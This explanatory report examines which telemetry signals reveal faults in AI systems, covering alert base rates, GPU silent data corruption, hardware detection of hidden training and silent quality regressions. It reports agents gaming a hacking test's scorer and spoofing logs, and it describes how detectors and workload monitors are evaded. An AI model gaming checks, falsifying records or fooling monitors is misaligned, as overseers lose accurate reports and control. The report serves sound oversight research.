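# Telemetry-based monitoring of AI systems: which operational signals are informative, blind or open to gaming

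## What is telemetry, and what makes a signal informative?

Telemetry is the stream of measurements and records that a running computer system and its infrastructure produce automatically. For an AI system, it includes response times, error counts, processor temperatures, usage figures and records of the actions the system took. Operators rely on it to infer how well the system is working because ground truth, meaning an independent determination of whether an output was correct or an action acceptable, is slow and expensive to get. Nobody can read everything a busy chatbot writes, and a lender that uses a model to score loan applications may wait years to find out which borrowers repay. The inference from telemetry is sometimes unsound because the measurements would have looked the same whether the system was working well or badly.

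*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines monitoring as any type of measurement of a system in working operation. It separates monitoring of the infrastructure from monitoring of whether the system still works as intended. Much telemetry describes the infrastructure, and problems arise when people treat it as evidence about the system's answers.

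Telemetry comes in three main forms: metrics, logs and traces. A metric is a number measured while the system runs, such as requests per minute. An operational metric describes how the service runs (speed, errors, load, cost) rather than whether its answers are right. A log is a time-stamped record of single events. A trace is the linked record of all the steps taken to serve one request or carry out one task, and each step is called a span. The *Signals* page of OpenTelemetry, the open-source project that publishes common formats for all three, uses "signal" to mean the forms themselves. In this report, the word means only a single reading that someone treats as evidence about a fault.

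### One chatbot request and one agent task

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke. The lowest layer of the system is the hardware, usually graphics processors, whose sensors measure temperature, memory use and how busy the chip is. One chip usually works on many users' requests at once, so its readings describe the whole batch, and nobody can assign them to the joke. The serving software runs on top of the hardware. It queues requests, feeds them to the model and sends the answers back. It also records how long the request waited, how long the answer took and whether anything ended in an error.

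OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* include a record of the model call itself. The application requested "gpt-4", and "gpt-4-0613" answered. The input was 52 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the output was 47; the application had limited the output to 200. The finish reason was "stop", meaning the model ended its answer before reaching that limit. The record also contains identifiers and a sampling setting.

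The record includes neither the question nor the joke. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* tells software makers to leave out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the operator opts in, because this content is bulky and often sensitive. If the model had returned a false medical claim of the same length instead of the joke, every field that describes the answer could be unchanged. A fault like this, which makes outputs worse without raising an error or an alert, is called a silent failure.

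An agent leaves a longer record. An agent is a model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell or a browser, and each request it makes to run a command or use a service, with the result returned, is a tool call. OpenTelemetry's smallest example has a user ask about the weather in Paris:

- The first model call takes in 47 tokens and puts out 17. Its finish reason is "tool_calls", because the model stopped in order to ask for a tool.
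- The application runs the tool. The span for this step holds the tool's name ("get_weather"), its type and an identifier for the call.
- The second model call takes in 97 tokens, since the tool's result is now part of the input, and puts out 52. It finishes with "stop".

An operator can see from this record that the model used a weather tool once and then answered. The record leaves out the city, the tool's result ("rainy, 57°F") and the final answer to the user, so an agent that looked up the wrong city could leave the same trace. With content capture on, the record is close to a transcript, which is the stored sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results (and its written reasoning, if the operator keeps it). A reader can then compare the tool's result with the answer. Operators usually choose between the two settings based on privacy and storage costs, but the choice also determines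 which faults anyone can find later.

### From the event to the reader

Information passes from an event to a sensor, from the sensor to a stored record, and from the record to a reader. It can be lost or altered at each step, usually without anyone acting in bad faith.

A sensor, whether a hardware counter or a piece of code, records only what its builder thought to include. Applications often run tools in their own code, which automatic recording may not cover, so OpenTelemetry asks developers to add the missing records by hand. If they forget, the trace has no span for a tool call that took place. Applications fill in the error field when an operation ends in an error, so the field stays empty when a tool returns a wrong number without failing. Some recorded values also come from other parties. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, the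 recording software should use the provider's token total if the provider supplies one. The same document warns that the provider's name in the record may differ from the actual provider, because several companies offer their models through the same interface.

Telemetry usually passes through a pipeline before it is stored. Dash0, which sells monitoring software, describes the pipeline's parts as receivers that take data in, processors that modify it and exporters that send it to storage and analysis tools. Some information is deliberately dropped or changed along the way. Operators keep only a sample of traces to save money, and software that chooses the sample at the start of a step can't take into account how the step ends. Histograms group response times into ranges and drop the individual values. Recording software may cut long messages short. The conventions also allow an operator's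 own code to change messages before they are recorded, in which case the stored version should be the changed one. This is a sensible way to remove a customer's address, but it means that a stored prompt is not proof of what the model received.

Field names change too. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the revisions to OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. One release renamed the provider field, every later release it lists brought further changes, and the conventions still had "Development" status as of May 2026. A dashboard that queries the old name will miss records written under the new one, and on many dashboards missing data looks much like an absence of problems.

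People may not look at a signal, or may not know what to do when they see it. Rao and colleagues report one NIST workshop participant's complaint that it was unclear what the plan was once monitoring had detected an anomaly. People also learn from experience which alarms to ignore, and the arithmetic below shows why they are often right to do so.

### Three tests for a signal

Suppose two runs of a system are identical except that one has a fault. If a signal's values follow the same distribution in both runs, it is a blind signal for that fault. For example, processor temperature is a blind signal for a chatbot that has started to give an outdated phone number. Measuring the temperature for longer or more precisely does not help detect the error.

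Passing that test is not enough, because other things may also change the reading. Response time goes up when a processor fails, but also when traffic rises or users paste in longer documents. Similarly, an operator who worries that a provider has quietly substituted a different model might set an alert for any mismatch between the model requested and the model that answered. In the joke example, the two names differ only because the provider's short name for the model resolved to a dated version, so the alert would go off all day with nothing wrong.

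How informative a signal is also depends on who can influence it. The influence can be direct, as when an agent with shell access edits a log file, or indirect, as when someone behaves so that the sensor gives the reading they want. It need not come from an attacker. A provider that bills by the token, for example, also supplies the token count. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained detectors to flag records of agent sessions in which an attacker had planted instructions and taken over the agent. The detectors relied partly on a quantity that the attacker partly controls. When the researchers altered that quantity in the attacked sessions, the share that one detector caught fell from 77% to 3%. They did not test whether the altered attacks would still have worked on the agent, so the result applies only to the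 detector's scores.

This last test distinguishes gaming from falsification, two ways a signal can become unreliable. A gamed signal improves without a matching improvement in what it stands for. Gaming requires a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, and someone or something with a reason to influence it (this is known as Goodhart's law). A falsified record no longer matches what happened because someone or something altered it or its source.

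An incident from July 2026 involved both gamed signals and falsified records. OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and the agents ended up attacking the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found in six days at OpenAI's offices. According to the Redwood colleague's summary (Greenblatt, 2026), agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. A score obtained that way is a gamed signal because the scorer really did award the points, but they don't measure hacking skill. Agents also tried to tamper with logs, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI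 and Hugging Face incident* gives METR's figure that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Those transcripts are falsified records, which mislead readers about what happened.

### How much an alert is worth

"Informative" can be given a number. The likelihood ratio of a reading is the probability of that reading when the fault is present, divided by its probability when the fault is absent:

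likelihood ratio = P(reading | fault) ÷ P(reading | no fault)

A reading with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change how likely the fault is, and a signal is blind if all its readings have a ratio of 1. A ratio above 1 makes the fault more likely, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely. For alarms, the two probabilities in the ratio can be calculated from figures that evaluations commonly report. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models that monitor other models for misbehaviour, uses the miss rate (the share of misbehaviour that the monitor fails to flag) and the false alarm rate (the share of harmless behaviour that it flags). The likelihood ratio of an alarm is the share of misbehaviour that the monitor flags (one minus the miss rate) divided by the false alarm rate.

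Calculating the chance of a fault from the likelihood ratio also requires the base rate, which is how common the fault is before anyone looks at the signal. The odds of a fault after the reading equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio.

When a fault is rare, even an alarm with a high likelihood ratio can produce mostly false alerts. For example, an alarm that goes off in 95% of faulty time windows and 1% of healthy ones has a likelihood ratio of 95. If the fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 windows, then 100,000 windows include 100 faulty ones, and the alarm goes off in 95 of them. It also goes off in 999 of the 99,900 healthy windows, so only about 9% of its 1,094 alerts are real. If each window lasts a minute, the operator gets between one and two real alerts a day and about fourteen false ones.

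Catching more faults hardly changes the share of alerts that are real, which would still be only 9% if the alarm never missed a fault. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that share to 49%. Even at 9%, an alert is useful because it raises the probability of a fault from 0.1% to 9%. It is worth checking if that takes ten seconds, but probably not if it means waking an engineer.

The absence of an alert also has a likelihood ratio. In this example, a quiet window lowers the chance of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000. If the signal is blind to the fault, a quiet window doesn't change that chance, but it looks the same on a screen.

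Combining signals can help. If two alarms of this quality both go off, and their false alarms are independent, the ratios multiply and the chance of a fault rises to about 90%. If a surge in traffic sets off both, the second alarm adds little evidence. Repeats of one alarm over an hour also add little if they all have the same harmless cause.

Intrusion detection has the same problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, begins with a medical example. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test for it is 99% accurate, only about 1% of positive results are correct. He then assumes a small computer network that writes a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate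 of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real, and he writes that "no-one will bother to care when the alarm goes off". Axelsson says that his traffic figures are assumptions, but the conclusion does not depend much on them as long as intrusions are rare.

The same calculation applies to recent detectors for AI agents. *StepShield* (2026), a benchmark of agents that go rogue, compares a language model acting as judge, which flags 95.4% of rogue runs and 5.6% of harmless ones, with a pattern-matching filter that flags 86% of rogue runs and 78% of harmless ones. The filter's detection rate is competitive, but its likelihood ratio is only 1.1 because it flags harmless runs almost as often as rogue ones. The detector of Abbasi and colleagues, whose catch rate collapsed in the experiment above, has a ratio of about 4 under normal conditions. At an attack rate of 2%, it would raise about twelve false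 alerts for every true one. The table compares these detectors with the worked example. The ratios and most of the shares are calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Alerts when the fault is present | Alerts when it is absent | Likelihood ratio | Real alerts at a 2% base rate | Real alerts at a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 95% | 1% | 95 | 66% | 8.7% |
| Language-model judge, *StepShield* | 95.4% | 5.6% | 17 | 26% | 1.7% |
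| Trained detector, Abbasi and colleagues | 77.1% | 19.2% | 4.0 | 7.6% | 0.4% |
| Pattern filter, *StepShield* | 86% | 78% | 1.1 | 2.2% | 0.1% |

Published figures can look much better than this because researchers choose the base rate. *StepShield* reports that 60% of its judge's alerts are real "even at realistic base rates", but it uses a rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in its own test set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict an unethical action before it happens, assumes 8%. That is the rate of malicious requests by users, used because the rate of misbehaviour by models was not available. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative if the monitor catches at least 75% of cases and at least 70% of its flags are correct. At an 8% base rate, this requires a likelihood ratio of at least about 27. If misbehaviour occurred once in 1,000 cases, fewer than 3%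 of the flags from a monitor that just met this standard would be correct. Most operators probably face a rate closer to that than to 8%, though good measurements of the real rate are scarce.

### Informative about what?

A likelihood ratio applies to a specific reading and a specific fault, so a signal can only be judged good or bad for a named fault. For example, the finish reason in the chatbot's record is "length" instead of "stop" when an answer breaks off at the token limit. This makes the field close to perfect evidence of a truncated answer, but almost no evidence of a false one.

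The ratio also depends on what the "no fault" cases are like. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions chosen for being hard to tell from attacks. Its ratio is about 6.5 for the ordinary sessions and about 2 for the difficult ones. The same detector will therefore be much less informative for a company whose legitimate work looks suspicious.

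The ratio also depends on the setting. The researchers trained this detector on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic agent sessions, and then ran it on AgentDojo, a collection recorded from other models with mostly different tools. There it flagged 22.5% of the compromised sessions and 22.4% of the benign ones. Its ratio had fallen from 4 to about 1, which made it a practically blind signal, yet it still produced alerts at a plausible rate. The researchers could detect the failure only because they had labels showing which sessions were compromised. The same failure can develop more slowly in a deployed system through drift, a change over time in the system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between inputs and correct answers.

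Measuring a signal's likelihood ratio for a fault requires cases where someone already knows whether the fault was present, such as past incidents, deliberately introduced faults, or outputs that people have checked. For a fault that nobody has yet seen or imagined, every signal's ratio is unknown.

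## What do speed, error and hardware metrics reveal?

Engineers have run large web services for decades, so they can judge measurements of speed, errors and load against many past faults. Google's engineers condensed that experience into four "golden signals". *Monitoring distributed systems*, a chapter by Google staff republished by O'Reilly, recommends putting some form of all four on a service's dashboard. Latency is the time between a request and its response. Traffic is the demand on the service, for example in requests per second. Errors are the share of requests that fail, and saturation is how full the service is.

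All four also apply to AI systems, but language models need a finer measure of latency because they generate answers one token at a time.

### How operators compute the numbers

A model first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the answer token by token (decode). Time to first token covers any queueing time plus prefill. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after the first, so it measures decode speed.

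Suppose the first token of an answer appears 0.8 seconds after the request arrives (the time to first token), and the last of 201 tokens appears after 8.8 seconds. The time per output token is 8 seconds divided by 200, or 40 milliseconds. If the server handles 32 such requests at once, its throughput is about 730 tokens per second. If it handles 64 at once and the time per output token rises to 60 milliseconds, throughput increases to about 1,000 tokens per second. An operator who watches only throughput would count this as an improvement, even though every user waits 12.8 seconds for a complete answer instead of 8.8.

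OpenTelemetry's current *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics* lists separate metrics for the client, meaning the application that calls the model, and for the server, which the model's operator monitors. The client metrics include token usage, total duration, time to first chunk and time per output chunk, where a chunk is a piece of the answer that arrives at once and may contain several tokens. If the client's times get worse and the server's do not, the problem is probably in the network or in a queue that the server doesn't measure.

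The table gives the usual calculations. Its last column lists harmless causes of the same reading, which lower the likelihood ratio of an alert.

| Metric | Calculation | Faults that move it | Harmless causes of the same reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | Time of first token minus time of request | Long queue, lost server, emptied cache | Longer prompts |
| Time per output token | Time from first to last token ÷ (output tokens − 1) | Slow or overheated chip, too many requests in a batch | A deliberate move to a larger model |
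| Throughput | Tokens or requests completed ÷ time | Crashed server, stalled queue | Fewer users at night |
| Error rate | Failed requests ÷ all requests | Outage, expired credentials, exhausted quota | One customer sending malformed requests |
| Saturation | Capacity in use ÷ capacity available | Memory leak, agent stuck in a loop | Growing popularity |
| Cache hit rate | Input tokens reused from the cache ÷ all input tokens | A change near the start of the prompt | More varied conversations |

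A false answer can leave speed, error and hardware metrics unchanged, and some faults improve them. A bug that cuts answers short reduces total duration, and a system that silently falls back on a smaller model will usually generate tokens faster.

The cache in the last row stores the model's intermediate work on the opening of a prompt, so that a later call with the same opening can skip it. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, a 2026 analysis by a company that sells monitoring software, covers records from more than a thousand of its customers. Among models that support caching, only 28% of calls reused any stored input. Yet Datadog estimates that 69% of input consisted of system prompts, the standing instructions that an application sends with every call. Datadog suspects that the layout of the prompt is usually to blame, because if something that changes, such as the date, comes early,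 nothing after it can match the stored version. A low hit rate is good evidence of wasted money and slower first tokens, but it is nearly useless for judging the quality of the answers.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose a service handles 1,000 requests, of which 980 take 1 second and 20 take 30 seconds. The mean is 1.58 seconds, although no request took close to 1.58 seconds. The median, the time within which half the requests finish, is 1 second, and so is the 95th percentile, the time within which 95% finish. The 99th percentile is 30 seconds.

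Percentiles can also mislead, for example when a dashboard averages them across servers. Suppose one server handled 900 of the fast requests and a second handled the other 100, including all the slow ones. Their 99th percentiles are 1 second and 30 seconds, which average to 15.5 seconds, but the correct figure for the service is 30. A percentile calculated from a histogram is only as precise as the histogram's ranges. If the top range is "over 10 seconds", waits of 11 and 30 seconds look the same.

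A timeout can remove slow requests from the latency figures. If the software gives up on any request after 10 seconds, the 20 slow requests become errors. In version 1.27 of its conventions, OpenTelemetry defined time to first token and time per output token for successful responses. An operator who also measures total latency only for successful responses would see 1 second at every percentile, and the fault would appear only as a 2% error rate. Including failed requests can also mislead, because a server that rejects requests instantly lowers the average. *The Four Golden Signals*, a short guide to Google's scheme, therefore recommends tracking the latency of successful and failed requests separately.

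Rare delays matter more for agents than for chatbots because one task can require many calls. If an agent makes 20 calls and each has a 2% chance of being slow, the chance that all 20 are fast is 0.98 to the power of 20, or 67%. The other 33% of tasks include at least one slow call. With the times above, a task with no slow calls takes 20 seconds and a task with one takes 49. This calculation assumes that slow calls are independent. If they come in bursts, fewer tasks are affected, but the affected tasks include several slow calls. Most agents are also simpler than this one. In Datadog's data, only 18% of requests to agent applications led to three or more service calls.

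### What "200 OK" certifies

Web services attach a status code to every response. A code of 200 ("OK") means the server accepted the request and handled it without detecting a failure. Codes in the 500s indicate a server failure, 401 indicates missing or invalid credentials, and 429 means the caller has sent too many requests.

An answer returned with an HTTP 200 status can still be false, irrelevant or incomplete. When a model streams its answer, the server normally sends the status before the text, so an answer that breaks off halfway still has a 200. The code also applies to only one connection. A post on Datadog's blog describes a system that generated dashboards with several parts missing. The system raised no error, but the trace showed that multiple tool calls had returned a 401 authentication error. New credentials fixed the problem.

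Google's *The Four Golden Signals* counts an HTTP 200 response with incorrect content as an error, just like an explicit failure. A developer can test for such errors on a shop's website by checking that the page contains a price, but testing a chatbot's answer requires knowing the right one. In practice, the error rate on an AI dashboard therefore usually includes only explicit failures. It stayed uninformative when bugs in Anthropic's serving software made Claude's answers worse in 2025.

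Explicit failures are still common enough to be worth counting. Datadog (2026) reported in an April press release that 5% of the model calls in its customers' records returned an error in February 2026, and that rate limits caused 60% of those errors. A rate limit is a provider's cap on how much one customer may use in a given period. Datadog's full analysis also covers March, when only 2% of calls failed and rate limits caused almost a third of the failures, nearly 8.4 million errors. Rate-limit errors thus fell from 3% of all calls to about 0.6% within a month, while all other errors fell from 2% to about 1.4%. The 5% figure is therefore a poor summary of how often model calls fail, because most of it came from customers exceeding their quotas in one particular month.

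Datadog acknowledges that its customers are an imperfect sample because they care more about performance and use cloud platforms more than companies in general. It also counts calls rather than tasks, so an application that fails three times and then succeeds contributes three errors, though its user may notice only a short delay. Retries can cause further errors, since each one adds to the load that caused the refusal, and Datadog warns that agents in long loops can turn a brief shortage into a lasting failure.

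### Gray failure

Suppose that 50 identical servers split the 1,000 requests in the earlier example evenly, and all 20 slow requests went to the same server. Its users would call it broken. But the software that spreads requests across servers often checks their health by sending a tiny test request every few seconds, and a server can answer that at once even while real requests take 30 seconds, so it keeps getting traffic. Engineers call this a gray failure, meaning that the server looks healthy to one part of the system and broken to another. Measuring latency separately for each server would expose the fault, since one server's median would be 30 seconds and every other server's would be 1 second.

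Gray failures waste a lot of time in training, where thousands of GPUs (graphics processors) work on one model and typically wait for the slowest of them at every step. *GUARD* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding slow machines in such clusters, built because the usual health checks mainly test whether a machine computes correctly and often miss those that compute correctly but slowly. *Holmes* (2025), which draws on measurements over tens of thousands of GPUs, found that some training steps took more than twice the normal time, and that these steps lengthened training more than failures did. This is plausible because a crash gets attention within minutes, whereas a slow machine may keep delaying all the others until someone looks for it.

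### What GPU counters count

NVIDIA's management library, NVML, provides the most familiar hardware readings. Its "GPU utilisation" is the share of a short sampling period during which at least one program was running on the chip, not the share of the chip's capacity in use. The common server version of NVIDIA's H100 has 132 compute units, and a program that keeps just one of them busy all the time gives a reading of 100%, the same as a program that uses all 132.

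Time spent waiting can also count as utilisation, because GPUs in a training run regularly exchange results and are still running a program while they wait for them. One slow machine can hold up thousands of GPUs while their utilisation stays close to 100%. High utilisation is therefore weak evidence of useful work, although low utilisation is good evidence that a chip is idle. Throughput is a better measure of useful work, and power draw also helps, since a waiting chip usually draws less power than a calculating one.

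Temperature and clock speed reveal cooling problems. A chip that gets too hot slows its clock to prevent damage, which raises the time per output token. Memory-error counters come from error-correcting code (ECC), extra bits stored with the data that let the hardware repair a single flipped bit and detect some larger errors. A rising repair count suggests that a memory module is wearing out. But ECC only checks whether stored data has changed, so it doesn't detect a wrong number computed by the chip.

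### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is a hardware fault in which a chip returns wrong results without triggering an error message. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook, now Meta, tested hundreds of thousands of machines for it over more than 18 months and found hundreds of faulty processors. That is very roughly one machine in a thousand, whereas earlier studies that simulated faults had suggested a rate closer to one in a million.

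Before decompressing a file, a Facebook system calculated its size and skipped the file if the size was zero. One machine occasionally got zero for files that were not empty, so the system never wrote them to the database. The machine's logs and health monitoring showed nothing wrong. Engineers eventually traced the problem to core 59 of its processor, which calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0 instead of 156. The core calculated 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly, so a test that used only that exponent would have missed the fault.

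Google found the same thing at about the same time. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) calls the faulty cores "mercurial". Reid (2021), a researcher who keeps public notes on papers, gives the rate at both companies as a few such cores per several thousand machines, but says it is unclear whether "machines" means processors. Both companies' studies concern ordinary processors rather than GPUs.

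Training large models has since made the problem urgent for GPUs. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's figure of one hardware failure about every 2.78 hours when training on 16,000 GPUs. The main training run for Llama 3, Meta's 2024 model, lasted 54 days, or about 470 failures at that rate. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions in that run, perhaps half a dozen, to silent corruption. This figure can only include corruption that someone noticed.

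Two studies from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, show how many hardware faults go unnoticed. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents Aegis, a detector that runs during training. Aegis uses checksums, compares results that training already computes twice, and repeats suspicious calculations when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Over 35 million GPU-hours, it found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. Only three of the 18 incidents had caused a visible training failure.

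This is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* reports weekly or biweekly cases in the training of Google's Gemini models, which is a similar rate, although Google and ByteDance use different chips and detection methods. ByteDance's rate fell during the deployment as engineers removed faulty GPUs, from 13 incidents in the first half to 5 in the second.

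In the other study, *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared telemetry from 23 defective GPUs in ByteDance's clusters with telemetry from healthy ones. Hardware exceptions, performance counters and status registers looked the same, memory-error counts did not correlate with the corruption, and clock speeds and temperatures were normal. All of these signals were blind to the fault. Zheng and colleagues say that memory was not the source of the corruption in their cases because ECC protected it. That may not hold everywhere, since Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single flipped bit in GPU memory that ECC failed to report.

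Testing the chips separately catches only some of the defective ones. Zheng and colleagues write that standard synthetic tests, which run intensive calculations on every GPU, missed more than 60% of the defective devices. Lei and colleagues tried the chip vendor's diagnostics on eight machines with known faults and caught two, while Aegis caught all eight within ten training runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the vendor because ByteDance had already screened its machines with offline stress tests, and these eight were the ones those tests had missed. Earlier work had put the diagnostics' catch rate at about 70%.

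The faults are hard to catch because they depend on the exact calculation and the exact numbers. When Zheng and colleagues replayed the workloads that had raised suspicion, some GPUs failed every time and others about once in 100 million replays. The faults also develop with age. Tests before deployment found only a quarter of the cases, and 40% appeared around a year after deployment, so passing a test on delivery is weak evidence that a GPU will stay free of faults over the following year.

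Comparing the outputs themselves does work. Zheng and colleagues' system, SDCHunter, replays the suspicious stretch of training on two groups of GPUs with identical inputs and looks for the first difference. It has resolved 40 incidents at ByteDance. The added running time limits how precisely it can locate that difference. Checking results only when GPUs exchange data adds 4.3% to the running time, but checking after every operation adds 684%. Heavy checking also lowered the error rate on two of the defective GPUs, probably because it changed the timing of the calculations.

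### Loss and gradient curves

Engineers who train a model already watch two numbers that depend on its calculations. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, measures how badly the model predicts its training data. The gradient norm is the overall size of the correction calculated at each training step. A sudden spike in either can be a sign of corruption. On a job with around 10,000 GPUs, Lei and colleagues once saw both jump, and the problem disappeared after they removed the faulty GPU and resumed training.

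Software bugs and numerical instability also cause spikes, however, and are more common than faulty chips. Engineers therefore tend to look for a bug first and may lose weeks on the search. Zheng and colleagues describe a training run in which the loss spiked, then spiked again when engineers repeated the run from the same saved state. The third and fourth attempts were normal. By the tenth attempt, the loss had spiked in six runs, at different steps. A software bug would normally cause a spike at the same step each time, so the irregularity was better evidence of a hardware fault than any single spike.

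A smooth loss curve is even weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Zheng and colleagues altered 10% of the values in a model's calculations, by 1% in one run and by 10% in another. The loss initially differed from that of an unaltered run by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training went on. Even a harmless change, moving a job from 128 GPUs to 64, shifted the loss more than a faulty GPU did. When corruption does show up in the loss, it does so well after the first wrong value, so engineers can't be sure which saved copies of the model are still sound.

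The effect of corruption also correlates strongly with how stable the training was to begin with, according to *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study that ran identical training jobs on faulty and healthy hardware. A loss curve is therefore most likely to expose a faulty chip in a run that was already unstable, but spikes in such runs also have the most alternative explanations.

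### Identifying a workload from hardware signals

Hardware readings reveal a good deal about what kind of work a chip is doing, but almost nothing about whether the result is right. This matters for proposals to regulate the training of powerful AI models, because an inspector would need to tell, without reading the company's code, whether a data centre is training a model or only running one (inference). *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) asked whether anyone could do this reliably, and several groups have since tried.

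In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine NVML readings once a second: GPU and memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a classifier that separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. The main physical reason training can be distinguished is that it includes a backward pass, which works out how to change the model and takes about twice as much computation as producing the output. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens.

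Their classifier catches 98.9% of training and wrongly flags 3.06% of other work, so it is about 32 times as likely to flag training as other work. In their data, where 62% of the runs were training, 97% of the flags were correct. If only 1 in 1,000 of the periods an inspector examined contained forbidden training, about 3% of the flags would be correct. Accuracy also depends on which chips the classifier has learned from. A classifier that had learned from eight GPU models remained more than 99% accurate on a ninth, but classifiers that had learned from a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

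Disguising training makes it harder to detect. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of evasion, most of which mixed training with other work or spread it out. Against the hardest families, the classifier's catch rate was only 43–87% when they were new to it. The more serious weakness is that software under the operator's control reads the counters. As Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge, the results hold only if the hardware prevents the operator from changing the readings.

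One way around this is to measure the electricity from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200 and sampled it about ten million times a second. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, they distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models the classifier had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was that the current briefly becomes quieter when the model is updated. The most effective disguise they tried reduced detection to 48–88%, depending on the model, but adding a rule that looks for these updates raised it to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%, though all of these results come from one chip.

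Both classifiers learn what training looks like, whereas the monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) records the operator's declared work and flags anything that looks different. On one H200 running a small model, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a typical delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would give an inspector more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, although a single alarm is too few to estimate the rate with any confidence.

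Kimpson's failures show how much the monitor depends on its reference recordings. When he left idle time out of all of them, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle, which was an obvious failure. When he left idle time out of the recordings that taught the monitor what normal work looks like, but included it in those that set the alarm threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so its output looked slightly better than the working monitor's. Deliberately running known training exposed the fault, because the working monitor flagged 100% of it and the broken one 0.17%. However, an operator who contaminates the reference recordings can produce a monitor that passes this check and still misses hidden training.

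Whole data centres are harder to monitor, and the evidence there is mostly theoretical. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a detector on a mathematical model of a data centre's power draw, where the detector must distinguish training from other kinds of load that imitate it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much hidden computation is possible given a power record, without trying to identify what a chip is computing.

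The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the two may converge technically, which would make their hardware signatures harder to tell apart. Companies also get better results from their models by using more computation for inference, so a regulator who could identify every training run might still miss much of what makes a system powerful.

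## How can answers get worse while the service looks healthy?

The error rate exposes a fault quickly when requests fail outright. Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) is a public notice of elevated errors in one of its models, and Anthropic deployed a fix six minutes after its first message. A fault that makes answers worse without causing errors can last much longer. One that began on Anthropic's servers in August 2025 lasted 30 days, and one in its coding agent in 2026 lasted 15 days.

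Anthropic's detailed accounts of both episodes are some of the best public evidence on how silent failures get past an operator's monitoring. However, they come from the company responsible, and outsiders can't check its figures for how many users each fault affected.

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software that serves the Claude models. Users began to complain in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation in late August. (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are Claude models of increasing size.)

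| Bug | Start | Repair | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | September 4; on all platforms by September 18 | Sonnet 4 |
| Output corruption | August 25 | August 28 for Opus, September 2 for Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug | August 25–26 | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and some of Sonnet 4 |

The routing error sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a new context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) of a million tokens, and those requests got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing (how the system spreads requests across servers) unintentionally raised the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.

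The routing was also "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-ups usually went there too. Some users therefore got a long series of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during this period. The fault affected a far larger share of users than of requests because each user sends many requests.

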